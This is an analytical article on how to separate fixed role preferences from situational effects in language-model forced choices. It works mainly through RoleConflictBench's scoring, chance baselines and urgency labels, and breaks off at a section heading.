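# Role preference and situational cues in language-model choices: how to tell a fixed preference from an effect of context

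## What is a role preference, and what would count as responding to the situation?

A role conflict arises when a person holds two social roles and cannot fulfil the duties of both. A social role is a position such as parent, police officer or friend, with duties that other people expect its holder to perform. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such conflicts for testing large language models (the systems behind chatbots), begins with a researcher who is working against a paper deadline when they get a call saying that their child has a high fever and needs to go to the emergency room. The researcher must decide which of the two roles should come first.

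Suppose a language model answers "parent", a choice most people would agree with. The model may have weighed the fever against the deadline, or it may favour parents over researchers in every story, even if the child were only bored. One reply can't show which kind of model gave it. Shin and colleagues note that further details could reverse the sensible choice, for instance if the researcher's career depends on this paper and a partner can easily look after the child. Asking again with those details added would be a better test, because the two kinds of model might then answer differently.

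A *role preference* is a model's tendency to choose one social role over another when the situation favours neither. A *situational cue* is a stated fact about the case that could change which option the model should choose, such as the severity of the fever or the presence of a partner. The *context effect* of a cue is the change in the model's choice probability when only that cue is changed. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and the experimenter estimates the probability by running the prompt many times and counting how often the model makes each choice.

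The invented numbers below show how often, out of ten runs, three imaginary models put the parent role first. The paper is due tonight in every story, and only the child's condition changes.

| Model | High fever, needs the emergency room | Fever, should see a doctor today | Runny nose, wants company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 |

The middle column is meant to be the case where the two demands are about equally urgent. An experimenter who ran only the high-fever story would see no difference between the three models. Across all three stories, Model A shows a role preference and no visible context effect. Model B has no role preference, since it splits evenly when the demands are balanced, but the child's condition moves it all the way from 0 to 10. Model C shows both effects. It leans heavily towards the parent in the balanced case, and its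 probability of choosing the parent still rises by 40 percentage points between a runny nose and a high fever. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from models like C, whose choices depend on both the role and the situation.

Adding more pairs of roles would not fix the one-column experiment. If a test always gave ambulance drivers an emergency and hairdressers a routine appointment, role and urgency would still vary together across ten thousand stories. The same pair has to appear under different circumstances. Even then, Model A's row calls for some caution, because a model already at ten out of ten cannot go higher, and a preference that strong can hide a weaker influence of the facts. A stronger cue favoring the other role, such as a deadline that decides whether the researcher keeps their job, might still change the model's choices.

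Work on moral dilemmas suggests that a model's baseline preference and its response to context can vary independently. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models scenarios in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They estimated the baseline probability of the rule-breaking action from 60 answers per scenario (three phrasings of the question, both orders of the options, ten repetitions). Then they changed one feature of the scenario, such as making the hostages "your family", and measured the probability again. They call the difference the "contextual preference shift", which is their term for the context effect. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that kept firmly to the rules at baseline shifted about as much as undecided ones, and in a regression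 of the new probability on the old one, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from 1. With 22 models, this is fairly weak evidence that the shift is independent of the baseline, and none of the scenarios set social roles against each other. Still, it is a good reason to measure the shift directly rather than guess it from the baseline.

### Forcing a choice

Nearly all of this research uses *forced choice*, in which the experimenter offers the model two options and asks it to pick one. Shin and colleagues show the model a short first-person story, ask which role the narrator should prioritise, and offer the two roles as A and B.

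The two-option format became popular because earlier methods worked badly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers first gave language models questionnaires designed for people, such as personality inventories and political surveys, and found that the results changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the permitted form of the answer. Models also have trouble using rating scales consistently. A choice between two options needs no scale, and the experimenter can repeat the question with the options swapped to detect a model that simply favors whichever comes first.

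Shin and colleagues acknowledge that people often settle role conflicts by negotiation or compromise. The researcher's partner might drive to the hospital, or the researcher might ask for an extension, and neither solution requires ranking the roles. A model that must answer A or B cannot propose either one.

A role preference is supposed to show when the situation favours neither side, but a model with no preference still has to choose a letter, and the order of the options can decide which. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this with financial gambles. It showed each pair in two mirrored layouts and counted how often a model picked the same physical slot both times, which means that position rather than content decided the choice. Position had no influence when one gamble was better on both return and risk. The rate reached 14% when higher return came with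 higher risk, and 42% when the two gambles were equally attractive by the fitted measure of the model's own preferences. A weak role preference measured in a balanced story, with the options in only one order, could therefore be just a preference for option A.

One remedy is to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds two answers, "Equal" and "Depends", to a set of moral dilemmas, then leaves those replies out of the ranking and reports their frequency separately. This small change matters because otherwise a forced choice by a model with no clear preference would be recorded as a preference.

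How much forced choices distort the inferred preferences depends on how an undecided chooser breaks ties. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines this in simulated individuals whose values conflict. If they break ties by coin toss, the forced answers do not bias the weights inferred for those values. Other ways of breaking ties bias the weights in different ways. The biased weights still led to nearly the best choices on average, so a fitted preference can predict decisions well and still be wrong about how strongly the chooser cares about each value.

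### Counting wins

The simplest summary of many forced choices is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the model chooses a given role. Over the thirty runs in the table, the parent's win rate is 100% for Model A, 50% for Model B and 83% for Model C.

A win rate depends on the stories as well as on the model. If Model B gets ten new stories, eight with the high fever and two with the runny nose, it will choose the parent eight times. Its win rate for the parent is then 80%, even though it has no preference for parents. The *conditional win rate* avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for cases where a role's demand is more urgent than its rival's, equally urgent, or less urgent. Model B's conditional win rates for the parent are 100%, 50% and 0%, and they do not change with the number of emergencies in the test. Model C's are 100%, 90% and 60%.

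### The Bradley–Terry model

Win rates have another weakness once there are more than two roles: a role can look strong because it met weak rivals. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which concerns language models as judges of text, describes counting wins and losses as a common way to pool comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model as the principled one. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. It gives each item a positive number, its strength π, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

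P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If "parent" has strength 4 and "researcher" has strength 1, the model predicts that "parent" wins 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the time. Strengths of 8 and 2 also give 80%, because only the ratio matters. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives the equivalent logarithmic form, in which each item has a score λ = ln π and the log odds of a win are the difference between the two scores. In this example, the log odds are ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39.

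If "friend" has strength 2, the parent beats the friend two times in three, and the friend beats the researcher two times in three. Multiplying these 2 to 1 odds gives 4 to 1, the same 80% as before, so the statistical model can predict the result of a contest between parent and researcher that nobody has run. It also corrects for the strength of a role's opponents. A role of strength 4 that only meets another role of strength 4 wins half its contests, while one that only meets the researcher wins 80%, but their fitted strengths would be equal as long as other comparisons link the two groups. The statistical model assumes that all roles can be ranked on a single scale. A language model that preferred parent to friend, friend to researcher, and researcher to parent would violate this assumption.

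The analyst estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Shin and colleagues do this with every choice a model makes and call the result the role-priority index. The formula has no term for the fever, so when Model B is given eight emergencies and two runny noses, the best-fitting strengths for parent and researcher are 4 and 1, the same as for a model that preferred parents four times in five regardless of the facts. Balancing the stories removes that error, but the strength is still an average over situations.

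### What "inherent" means

Shin and colleagues describe a larger strength as a higher "inherent priority" for the role, and they also refer to "learned" and "intrinsic" preferences. These words suggest more than the experiments can show. *Inherent* is defensible only in the narrow sense that the preference stays stable across the contexts tested.

Even a bare question is a context. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models pairwise questions, both on their own and within tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. Changing the task changed the answers far more than rewording the question did. On subjective questions about countries, all five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more when asked the bare question than they did on average across the tasks, so even the neutral prompt had a slant. Similarly, a preference for parents that persists across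 a thousand bare questions shows only that the preference is stable when the question is bare.

An "inherent" preference can still come from training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In fine-tuning, it then learns from examples of good answers and from judgements about which answers are better. Shin and colleagues tested versions of OLMo2, an open model, from before and after fine-tuning. Family roles held 56.9% of the preference share in the pretrained version and 42.9% in the final one. The lean towards family existed before fine-tuning and shrank afterwards, so both stages shaped the preference that a user of the finished model would see.

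Researchers have to intervene in training or observe it to find out where a tendency comes from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated this with different random seeds. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to change an answer when only the framing changes. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

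*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) has a different emphasis. It tested models on contested topics such as immigration at intervals during fine-tuning, and found that the first stage, training on example answers, largely set the positions the models expressed. The effect depended heavily on the examples used. One small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration after training on one dataset, but only 1 point more likely after training on another. The two findings are compatible, since biases in reasoning and political stances need not have the same origin, and *Value Drifts* deliberately left out pretraining. Neither study measured preferences between social roles, but the method still applies, because two finished models can give identical answers to every role conflict after acquiring the habit at different stages, and further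 questioning can't reveal that difference.

### Advice and simulation

The distinction matters when people ask a model for personal advice. Someone who explains that their partner is at home, their child's fever is mild and their contract depends on the paper wants the model to take those facts into account. If the model's preference for the parent role is strong enough, it will give the same advice it would have given without them, and it will do the same for everyone else who asks. The advice may still be good, even though it ignores this person's circumstances. How people themselves settle role conflicts is relevant to judging whether it is.

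In social simulations, researchers use language models to stand in for people and study how the simulated group behaves. If every simulated parent leaves work early, the researcher needs to know whether the simulated circumstances caused that behaviour or the model was already disposed to it. *RoleCDE* (2026), a test of models instructed to play particular characters, found a related persistent tendency. When a character's values conflicted with the conduct that safety training encourages, the models systematically chose the approved conduct, even with explicit instructions about the role. This tendency varied little with the difficulty of the dilemma but considerably with the type of role.

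## What do conditional win rates show that a single score hides?

Shin and colleagues plot every role's conditional win rate at each of RoleConflictBench's three urgency levels (1 routine, 2 important but deferrable, 3 critical). They also summarize each model's choices in a single sensitivity score, S, and conclude from it that none of the ten models they tested follows urgency better than random choice would. The plot supports a milder conclusion, and most of the difference comes from how S is calculated.

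### Reading the three lines

The plot covers GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The horizontal axis orders the 65 roles by role-priority index, from air traffic controller at the left to mentee at the right. Each role has three points, one per urgency relation, and lines join the points across roles.

The vertical gap between the top and bottom lines is the effect of urgency, measured as the rise in a role's win rate when its demand goes from less urgent than its rival's to more urgent. The slope of the lines reflects role preference. An urgency-following policy, which always picks the more urgent demand and splits ties evenly, would produce three flat lines at 100%, 50% and 0%. A role-following policy, which always picks the same role of a pair, would produce three lines that coincide. If its choices followed a single ranking of roles, those lines would fall from near 100% at the left to near 0%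 at the right.

GPT-4.1's plot shows both a gap between the lines and a slope. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Shin and colleagues reported that almost every role won most often when its demand was more urgent, less often when the demands were equally urgent, and least often when its demand was less urgent. They called the influence of urgency significant. But all three lines also fell steeply from left to right, so they concluded that role preference had the stronger influence.

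Sorting roles by the role-priority index guarantees a downward slope in win rates even for a chooser with no preferences, because the index comes from the same choices as the win rates. Each role appears in about 428 stories. If every choice were a coin flip, the highest win rate among the 65 roles would be about 56% and the lowest about 44%. The fall in GPT-4.1's win rates is evidence of role preference only because it is much steeper than this.

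The slope and the gap are hard to compare fairly. The full drop from air traffic controller to mentee contrasts the two most extreme of 65 roles, and a benchmark with more unusual roles would probably show a bigger drop. The gap is an average that includes mild differences in urgency. "More urgent" covers level 2 against 1, 3 against 2, and 3 against 1, and only the last of these compares a critical demand with a routine one. A fairer comparison would be between the gap and the typical difference between two randomly chosen roles.

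Each point on the plot is also an average over the roughly 48 opponents a role met. Suppose the parent's win rate rises by 50 percentage points when the parent's demand becomes the more urgent one. The plot would look the same whether urgency raised the win rate moderately against every opponent, or raised it from 0 to 100% against half of them and left it unchanged against the rest.

### What S adds together

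In the version of the paper published in July 2026, S starts from pairs of roles instead of single roles. The benchmark has 1,546 pairs, such as father and judge, and nine stories for each, one for every combination of urgency levels. That makes three stories in which the first role's demand is more urgent, three ties, and three in which it is less urgent. Call the first role's win rates in these groups p_high, p_equal and p_low. The urgency-following policy would have rates of 1, 0.5 and 0, and S is the squared distance from those values:

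S = mean of (p_high − 1)² + mean of (p_equal − 0.5)² + mean of (p_low)²

Each mean covers all pairs, and Shin and colleagues multiply the total by 100 for reporting. For a role-following policy that always picks the first role, all three rates equal 1, so the score is 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, reported as 125.

The calculations from here on follow from the definition of S, the design and the published totals in Shin and colleagues' paper, but they do not appear in it. They have not been checked against the models' individual answers. The paper links to a public repository of code and data, and if that includes every answer, anyone can replace the ranges below with exact values.

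An average of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how far the values spread around their average. Let m be the share of unequal stories in which the more urgent role wins. It doesn't matter to S which role of a pair comes first, because swapping them just exchanges the first and third terms. Counting each pair once from each side therefore leaves S unchanged, and it makes the average of p_high equal to m, the average of p_low equal to 1 − m, and the average of p_equal exactly one half. The score then splits into four parts:

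S = 2(1 − m)² + variance of p_high + variance of p_equal + variance of p_low

Only the first part depends on how often the model follows urgency overall. The variances measure how much the win rates differ from one pair to another, and strong role preferences increase these variances. A model can get a high S because urgency has little effect on its choices, because it strongly prefers one role in some pairs, or both.

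Two more imaginary models, D and E, show how much this matters. Model D picks the more urgent role 75% of the time in every pair and splits ties evenly. Its win rates are the same in all pairs, so the variances are zero and S is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, or 12.5.

In half of the pairs, Model E always picks the more urgent role, again splitting ties evenly. In the other half, it always picks the same role. The first half scores 0 on S and the second half scores 125, so the average is 62.5. Model E also picks the more urgent role in 75% of unequal stories. It does so in all of them in the first half and in 50% in the second, where the role it always picks is the more urgent one half the time. The first part of the formula is 12.5 for both models, and Model E's other 50 points come from variance.

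Moving a role from less urgent to more urgent raises its win rate by 50 points on average in both models. In Model D, the win rate rises from 25% to 75% in every pair. In Model E, it rises from 0% to 100% in half of the pairs and doesn't change in the rest. Two models can therefore differ by 50 points in S even when urgency has the same average effect in both.

A user might well care about the difference between Models D and E, because Model E ignores urgency completely in half of the pairs, while Model D is somewhat unreliable in all of them. S differs between the two models, but the same increase in S could also come from a model that follows urgency less often.

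### Do the models do worse than a coin?

The ten published scores range from 72.06 to 85.63. Shin and colleagues compare them with a random baseline of 50 and conclude that the models' contextual sensitivity "underperforms even random chance".

The score of 50 comes from setting the win rate to exactly one half in all three terms, which gives 0.25 + 0 + 0.25. Coin flips would produce this score if each pair had an unlimited number of stories. But the benchmark has only three stories for each urgency relation, so a role's win rate must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and squaring these unavoidable departures from one half raises the score. The table gives the squared distances for each possible result of three fair coin flips.

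| Wins out of three | Chance | Distance from 1, squared | Distance from 0.5, squared | Distance from 0, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 4/9 | 1/36 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/9 | 1/36 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

The three averages add up to 3/4, so a fair coin flipped for each story has an expected score of 75. With n stories per relation, the coin's expected score is 50 + 75/n, which is close to 50 only when n is large.

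Over 1,546 pairs, the standard deviation of the coin's score is about 1.1 points, so roughly 95% of coin-flipping runs would score between 72.8 and 77.2. GPT-4.1 (73.26), Qwen3-30B-Base (75.24) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (76.53) fall inside that range. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, at 72.06, and the other six models did worse. GPT-4.1 wrote the benchmark's stories, but Shin and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second set. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.25 on that set, which is clearly better than a coin would score if the set has the same design.

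So the claim that every model does worse than chance is wrong for at least one model and unsupported for three others. The remaining six could still pick the more urgent role at least as often as a coin does. For example, a model might always pick the same role in two thirds of the pairs and follow urgency in the remaining third, flipping a coin for ties there. It would pick the more urgent role in 67% of unequal stories, compared with 50% for a coin. Yet its expected score would be about 86, slightly worse than that of OLMo2-32B-Base, which has the worst published result. A score above 75 shows that the pattern of choices is further from the urgency-following policy than a coin's pattern is, and firm role preferences alone can cause this.

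Statisticians know the upward bias from work on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days when they say 70%. The simplest measure of calibration error groups the forecasts and averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and each group's observed frequency, which stands in for the true one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains that this "plug-in" estimate is too high, and that the size of the excess can differ between models. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a test based on the plug-in estimate rejects well-calibrated models too often. The usual remedy is to estimate the excess and subtract it.

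For S, the standard correction subtracts 1/9 from a pair's squared distance whenever three stories with the same urgency relation split two to one, and subtracts nothing when they split three to zero. A coin produces two-to-one splits three quarters of the time, so the correction lowers its expected score by 25 points, back to 50.

This correction treats every two-to-one split as luck, which is questionable here. Shin and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model give the same answer every time, and the three unequal stories in a group have different urgency levels. A model might stick with its favourite when the rival's demand is one level more urgent but abandon it when the demand is two levels more urgent. It would then split two to one every time, and the subtraction would remove part of a real departure from the urgency-following policy. Comparing the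 raw scores with 75 avoids this problem, although it doesn't show why a model reached its score.

Even a model that follows urgency perfectly can't score 0 on this benchmark. Ties come in groups of three, so one role must win at least two in each group, which raises the score by at least 1/36, or 2.8 points. If the model settles ties at random, the increase averages 8.3 points. Accounting for three-story groups in the same way raises Model D's expected score from 12.5 to about 33 and Model E's from 62.5 to about 67.

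### Why the two versions give different scores

The September 2025 version reported much lower scores, from 44.21 to 55.31. GPT-4.1 scored 46.28 in that version and 73.26 in the one Shin and colleagues published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Someone comparing the two might think the model had become less responsive to urgency.

GPT-4.1's choices seem to have hardly changed between the first version and the published one. Shin and colleagues sort the roles into five social domains: family, occupation, society, relationships and religion. The family share of GPT-4.1's preferences went from 16.4% to 16.3%, the occupation share went from 70.4% to 70.3%, and the other three shares changed by at most 0.1 points. The averaging did change, however. The first version calculated each role's win rate over all its opponents and then took squared distances,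 whereas the published version takes squared distances pair by pair.

Averaging by role before squaring removes much of the variance. Each role has about 143 stories per urgency relation, so the coin's expected score is 50 + 75/143, or about 50.5. Averaging also hides some consistent favouritism. A model that strictly follows a single ranking of roles scores 125 by pair but only about 75 by role, because a role in the middle of the ranking beats half of its opponents, so its win rate is near 50%, as it would be if the model had no preference.

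| Chooser | S averaged by role (2025) | S averaged by pair (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency-following, coin for ties | about 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Fair coin | about 50.5 | 75 |
| Strict role ranking | about 75 | 125 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.28 | 73.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53.07 | 80.41 |

GPT-4.1 does better than the coin in both columns, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini does worse in both. The coin's score by role has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so GPT-4.1's 4-point lead in the first version is too large to be luck. Its lead in the published version is under 2 points, which luck could explain. The published comparison with 50 would have been nearly right for the old scores, but it is 25 points off for the new ones.

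Averaging by pair does have the advantage of showing fixed preferences that averaging by role can hide. Suppose Model E's fixed favourites follow no overall ranking, so that each role is the favourite in half of its fixed pairs. Every role would then win 75% of its more urgent stories, 50% of its ties and 25% of its less urgent ones, as in Model D. The two models would have the same three-line plot and the same scores averaged by role. Only the results for each pair would show that half of Model E's choices don't depend on urgency.

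### How little one score pins down

If S mixes two things, we can test how much a published value reveals about either one. For GPT-4.1's score of 73.26, we can find the highest and lowest shares of unequal stories in which the model could have followed urgency.

Part of the score comes from ties, which give no information about the effect of urgency. They contribute 25 points if one role wins all three ties in every pair, and 2.8 points if every pair splits two to one. The rest of the score comes from the unequal stories. Each pair has two groups of these, three where the first role is more urgent and three where the second is. A group contributes 11.1 points if the less urgent role wins once, 44.4 if it wins twice, and 100 if it wins all three times.

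The share of unequal stories in which the model follows urgency is highest if the ties contribute their full 25 points. That leaves 48.26 points for the unequal stories, or an average of 24.13 per group. Because of the squaring, three failures in one group add 100 points, while three in separate groups add only 33.3 in total. The model therefore reaches that average with the fewest failures if it fails completely in 24.13% of the groups and not at all in the others. It would then follow urgency in about 76% of unequal stories.

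The share is lowest under the opposite arrangement, where ties contribute only 2.8 points and the failures are spread as evenly as possible, with one or two in each group. The failures account for the remaining 35.24 points per group if 72.4% of the groups have two failures and the rest have one. The model then picks the less urgent role in 57.5% of the unequal stories and follows urgency in about 43%. The same steps give ranges for the other models.

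| Model | Published S | Lowest possible share following urgency | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 39% | 72% |
| OLMo2-32B-Base | 85.63 | 36% | 70% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best published score and OLMo2-32B-Base the worst, but their ranges overlap so much that you can't tell from S alone which of them picks the more urgent role more often.

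The reported order of the win rates narrows GPT-4.1's range. If roles win more often when their demand is more urgent than when it is less urgent, the more urgent side must win more than half of the unequal stories. The first version's score gives a slightly higher minimum for this share, m, assuming that the score was calculated from the same choices and that roles carry roughly equal weight. Variances cannot be negative, so 2(1 − m)² can be at most 0.4628, and m must be at least 52%.

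Therefore m is between 52% and 76%. A role's win rate rises by 2m − 1 on average when the role goes from less to more urgent, so the mean effect of urgency on GPT-4.1 could be anything from about 4 percentage points, which is very little, to about 52, which is as large as the effect on Models D and E.

The claim that role preferences dominate fits the upper part of the range better than one might expect. Suppose GPT-4.1 behaved like Model E, with a fixed favourite in some pairs, and always chose the more urgent role in the others. To score 73.26, it would need fixed favourites in 48% to 58% of the pairs, depending on how it handled ties, and it would pick the more urgent role in 71% to 76% of unequal stories. With many more fixed favourites, its score would be closer to 125. Shin and colleagues write that the scores "gravitate towards" that value, but GPT-4.1's is over 50 points below it.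 Such a model can combine strong role preferences with a score near 73 only if urgency decides a large share of the other pairs.

### What to report instead

Three numbers would describe these choices better than S does. The first is the mean effect of urgency, which is p_high minus p_low averaged over pairs. The second is the spread of that effect across pairs, which separates a model that responds moderately in every pair from one that responds fully in some pairs and not at all in others. The third is the flip share, the share of pairs in which each role wins at least one of the nine stories. The table gives the true mean and spread for five choosers, in percentage points, with the flip share and the score expected from nine stories per pair.

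| Chooser | Mean effect of urgency | Spread (standard deviation) | Pairs with any flip | Expected S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency-following, coin for ties | 100 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Model D | 50 | 0 | 99.8% | 33 |
| Model E | 50 | 50 | 50% | 67 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 99.6% | 75 |
| Role-following | 0 | 0 | 0% | 125 |

The mean effect is the easiest of these to estimate well. It involves no squares, so having only three stories per relation does not bias it, and with 1,546 pairs the random error is small. Random error inflates the spread, as it does S. If an analyst calculated each pair's effect from three stories per relation, a fair coin would appear to have a spread of 41 points, although urgency has no effect on it in any pair. Repeating a question wouldn't help much at temperature 0. The experimenter needs more stories for each pair and urgency relation, or has to estimate the expected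 random spread and subtract it.

Flips also need a baseline, as the row for the coin shows. The coin's choice flips in nearly every pair, but never because of urgency. Shin and colleagues come close to measuring flips in an appendix, where they calculate the entropy of GPT-4.1's choices in each pair. Entropy is zero when one role wins every story and highest when the wins divide evenly. On average, it was 0.16 higher for the benchmark's stories than for stories written from the role names alone, a difference far too large to be chance. The added circumstances therefore made the outcomes less uniform within pairs. However, entropy doesn't measure whether choices follow urgency, and it would rise just as much if the model had started to favour the less urgent role.

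For other dilemmas, Sauter and Schirmer report a flip rate, the share of scenarios in which a change of context reverses the preferred action, alongside the average shift in probability. They also report "boundary mass", the share of scenarios in which the model was already close to 50/50 before the change. If boundary mass is high, a high flip rate may only mean that the model was undecided to begin with, so a flip matters more when it reverses a firm preference.

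*Framing Matters* (2026) tests whether the wording of a problem changes a model's decision. It compares the flip rate under reframing with the rate under plain paraphrase, which changes the words but not the framing. Some decisions flip under paraphrase too, and those flips reflect instability. The paper also records how far the probabilities moved in each case. This separates flips that took a large shift from those that took only a small one, and it shows large shifts that didn't change the decision.

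RoleConflictBench's design also makes it possible to check whether changes in urgency move a model's choice toward the more urgent role or away from it. For every story in which the father's demand is at level 3 and the judge's is at level 1, there is a matching story with the levels exchanged. Across the two stories, the model can pick the more urgent role both times, the same role both times, or the less urgent role both times. Random choice would produce these results in 25%, 50% and 25% of cases. A model that always followed urgency would produce only the first result, and one that always favored the same role would produce only the second. Each of the 1,546 role pairs has three such matches, which gives 4,638 per model. The 1,546 matches that set level 3 against level 1 could be reported in a separate row.

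## Is urgency a fair yardstick for these choices?

Shin and colleagues count a model as responsive to the situation when it picks the role with the higher urgency level. In their abstract, they present urgency as a way to allow "objective evaluation within this subjective domain". This works only if the urgency levels are right and urgency is a good reason for choosing a role. Their evidence supports the first condition fairly well, at least for the short descriptions of each demand, but has little bearing on the second.

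### Do people agree with the levels?

Each role in the benchmark has three duties. For each duty, GPT-4.1 wrote three situations, one per urgency level. Three of the researchers checked every set and kept it only if they all approved. By their criteria, failing to act immediately in a level 3 situation would have significant professional or interpersonal consequences.

As an outside check, they drew 300 conflicts at random and asked three independent annotators to judge which of the two situations was more urgent, or whether they were tied, regardless of which role the annotators would put first themselves. The majority answer matched the labels in 98% of cases. The annotators also agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.86). This statistic is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, so they disagreed about 14% as much as people answering at random.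 A majority vote hides some individual errors, but if the annotators erred independently, each must still have matched the labels about 92% of the time.

The ties are more puzzling, because people comparing urgency freely would rarely find two demands exactly equal. A third of the benchmark's conflicts pair two situations of the same level, so a random sample of 300 should contain about 100 ties. With only about six mismatches in the whole sample, the majority must have called nearly all of these a tie. This is probably because the instructions defined the three levels, so an annotator could sort each situation into a level and then compare the levels. If so, the 98% shows that the situations fit their definitions, but two demands on the same level could still differ in urgency.

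In one published example of such a tie, a son usually phones his parents every week, and a friend on the way to the airport thinks he left his passport at home and wants it brought right away. Both demands are rated level 2 for urgency, though most people would probably say the passport is more urgent. GPT-4.1 chose the friend, which looks like a sensible response to the facts, but the analysis records it as a win for "friend" at equal urgency.

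Shin and colleagues also put the question about urgency to three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the full benchmark. They measured the models' agreement with the labels by Cohen's weighted kappa, which compares disagreement with chance and penalises reversing the order more than confusing a tie with a difference. The models scored between 0.55 and 0.57 overall, and 0.67 or 0.68 on the roughly 9,000 conflicts where the levels differ.

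Assuming that the judges didn't lean towards the role listed first, we can infer from these figures that they called at most about half of the labelled ties a tie, far fewer than the human annotators did. Either the models are worse at recognising equal urgency, or the annotators relied more on the definitions. New annotators could rate each situation separately on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing the definitions. Their ratings would help to decide between these explanations and would show how much urgency varies within a level.

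The judges disagreed with some of the labels, so a model that always followed urgency as it saw it could still choose the role with the lower label. Suppose a model read urgency exactly as these judges did, always chose the role it judged more urgent, and split evenly when it saw a tie. It would choose the role with the higher label in about 84% of the unequal cases, or somewhat less if the kappa was calculated with squared penalties. GPT-4.1's share is between 52% and 76%, based on limits worked out from its published scores. Some of its distance from 100% could therefore come from reading urgency differently from the labels.

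None of the three judges was among the ten models that Shin and colleagues tested. It would also be useful to ask GPT-4.1 itself which demand is more urgent and, in a separate conversation, which role should come first. If it recognised that the father's demand was more urgent and still put the role of judge first, it would be prioritising something other than urgency. If it got the urgency wrong, the problem would be in how it read the demands.

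### When the story changes the urgency

The annotators compared one-sentence situations, but the tested models read stories of 100 to 200 words that GPT-4.1 had written from those sentences. The stories sometimes change how urgent a demand is. In one published example, a delivery worker has a package that "arrives slightly later than expected, but still within the same day", which is level 1. The same worker, as a citizen, wants to watch an online forum of election candidates that is streaming now, which is level 2. In the story, the package belongs to a Mrs. Lee, who is probably waiting by her window, "expecting her medication before nightfall". A model that puts the delivery first may be responding to the medication, but its answer counts as choosing the less urgent demand.

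The instructions to the story writer, GPT-4.1, make this kind of drift likely. They called for a vivid episode with an "inner emotional struggle" and included the two situations without their urgency levels. A story has little struggle if one demand is trivial, so making the weaker demand more serious helps meet the instructions.

Two other published stories change in the same direction. A judge has a file to look over for a simple hearing in two weeks, which is level 1, but in the story he is already behind on his casework and the file needs his full attention. A son occasionally asks his parents whether everything is well at home, also level 1, but in the story he listens to his mother confide her worries around midnight. GPT-4.1 chose the competing level 3 demand in both cases, so the changes didn't reverse its decision. Drift does happen, but these examples are too few to establish how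 often.

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that drift reverses the order of urgency in a share r of the unequal stories and makes the two demands equal in a further share t. If the model responds to the urgency in the finished story, and drift is unrelated to the roles, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − t − 2r)

If r is 10% and t is 20%, a model that perfectly followed the urgency of the finished stories would pick the role with the higher label only 80% of the time, and the measured effect would be 60 percentage points instead of 100. These shares are invented, but they don't seem too high for stories meant to make both demands feel pressing.

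Drift would be more misleading if it favoured certain roles. For example, GPT-4.1 might add medicine to a delivery more readily than it adds anything serious to a hairdresser's appointment. The delivery worker would then be chosen more often because the stories contain better reasons for choosing that role, and the analysis would mistake this for a role preference. When Shin and colleagues gave the generator only the names of the roles in early trials, it showed a related bias, almost always placing doctors in life-threatening emergencies and telemarketers only in sales calls. Writing the situations in advance fixed this at the first stage, but the story writer could reintroduce some of the bias.

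The second set of stories, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, doesn't rule this out. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same on both sets (73.26 and 73.49), which suggests that it has no advantage with stories it wrote. But the scores would also be similar if both models exaggerated the weaker demand in similar ways when writing the stories.

Rating the finished stories would detect drift directly. New annotators would read what the models read, without seeing the assigned levels, and rate the urgency of each demand separately. The analyst could then count how often the ratings order the demands differently from the labels, and check whether some roles gain urgency more often than others. With 300 stories, a drift rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The analyst could also group the models' choices by the new ratings. If urgency then had a much larger effect, drift had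 made the effect look smaller than it was.

A simpler check needs no annotators. The experimenter can show the models the two original sentences without the story and ask the same question. If urgency has a larger effect on those answers, something in the stories weakens it. Drift is one possible cause, but a longer text also contains more details that might distract the model.

### Urgency and stakes

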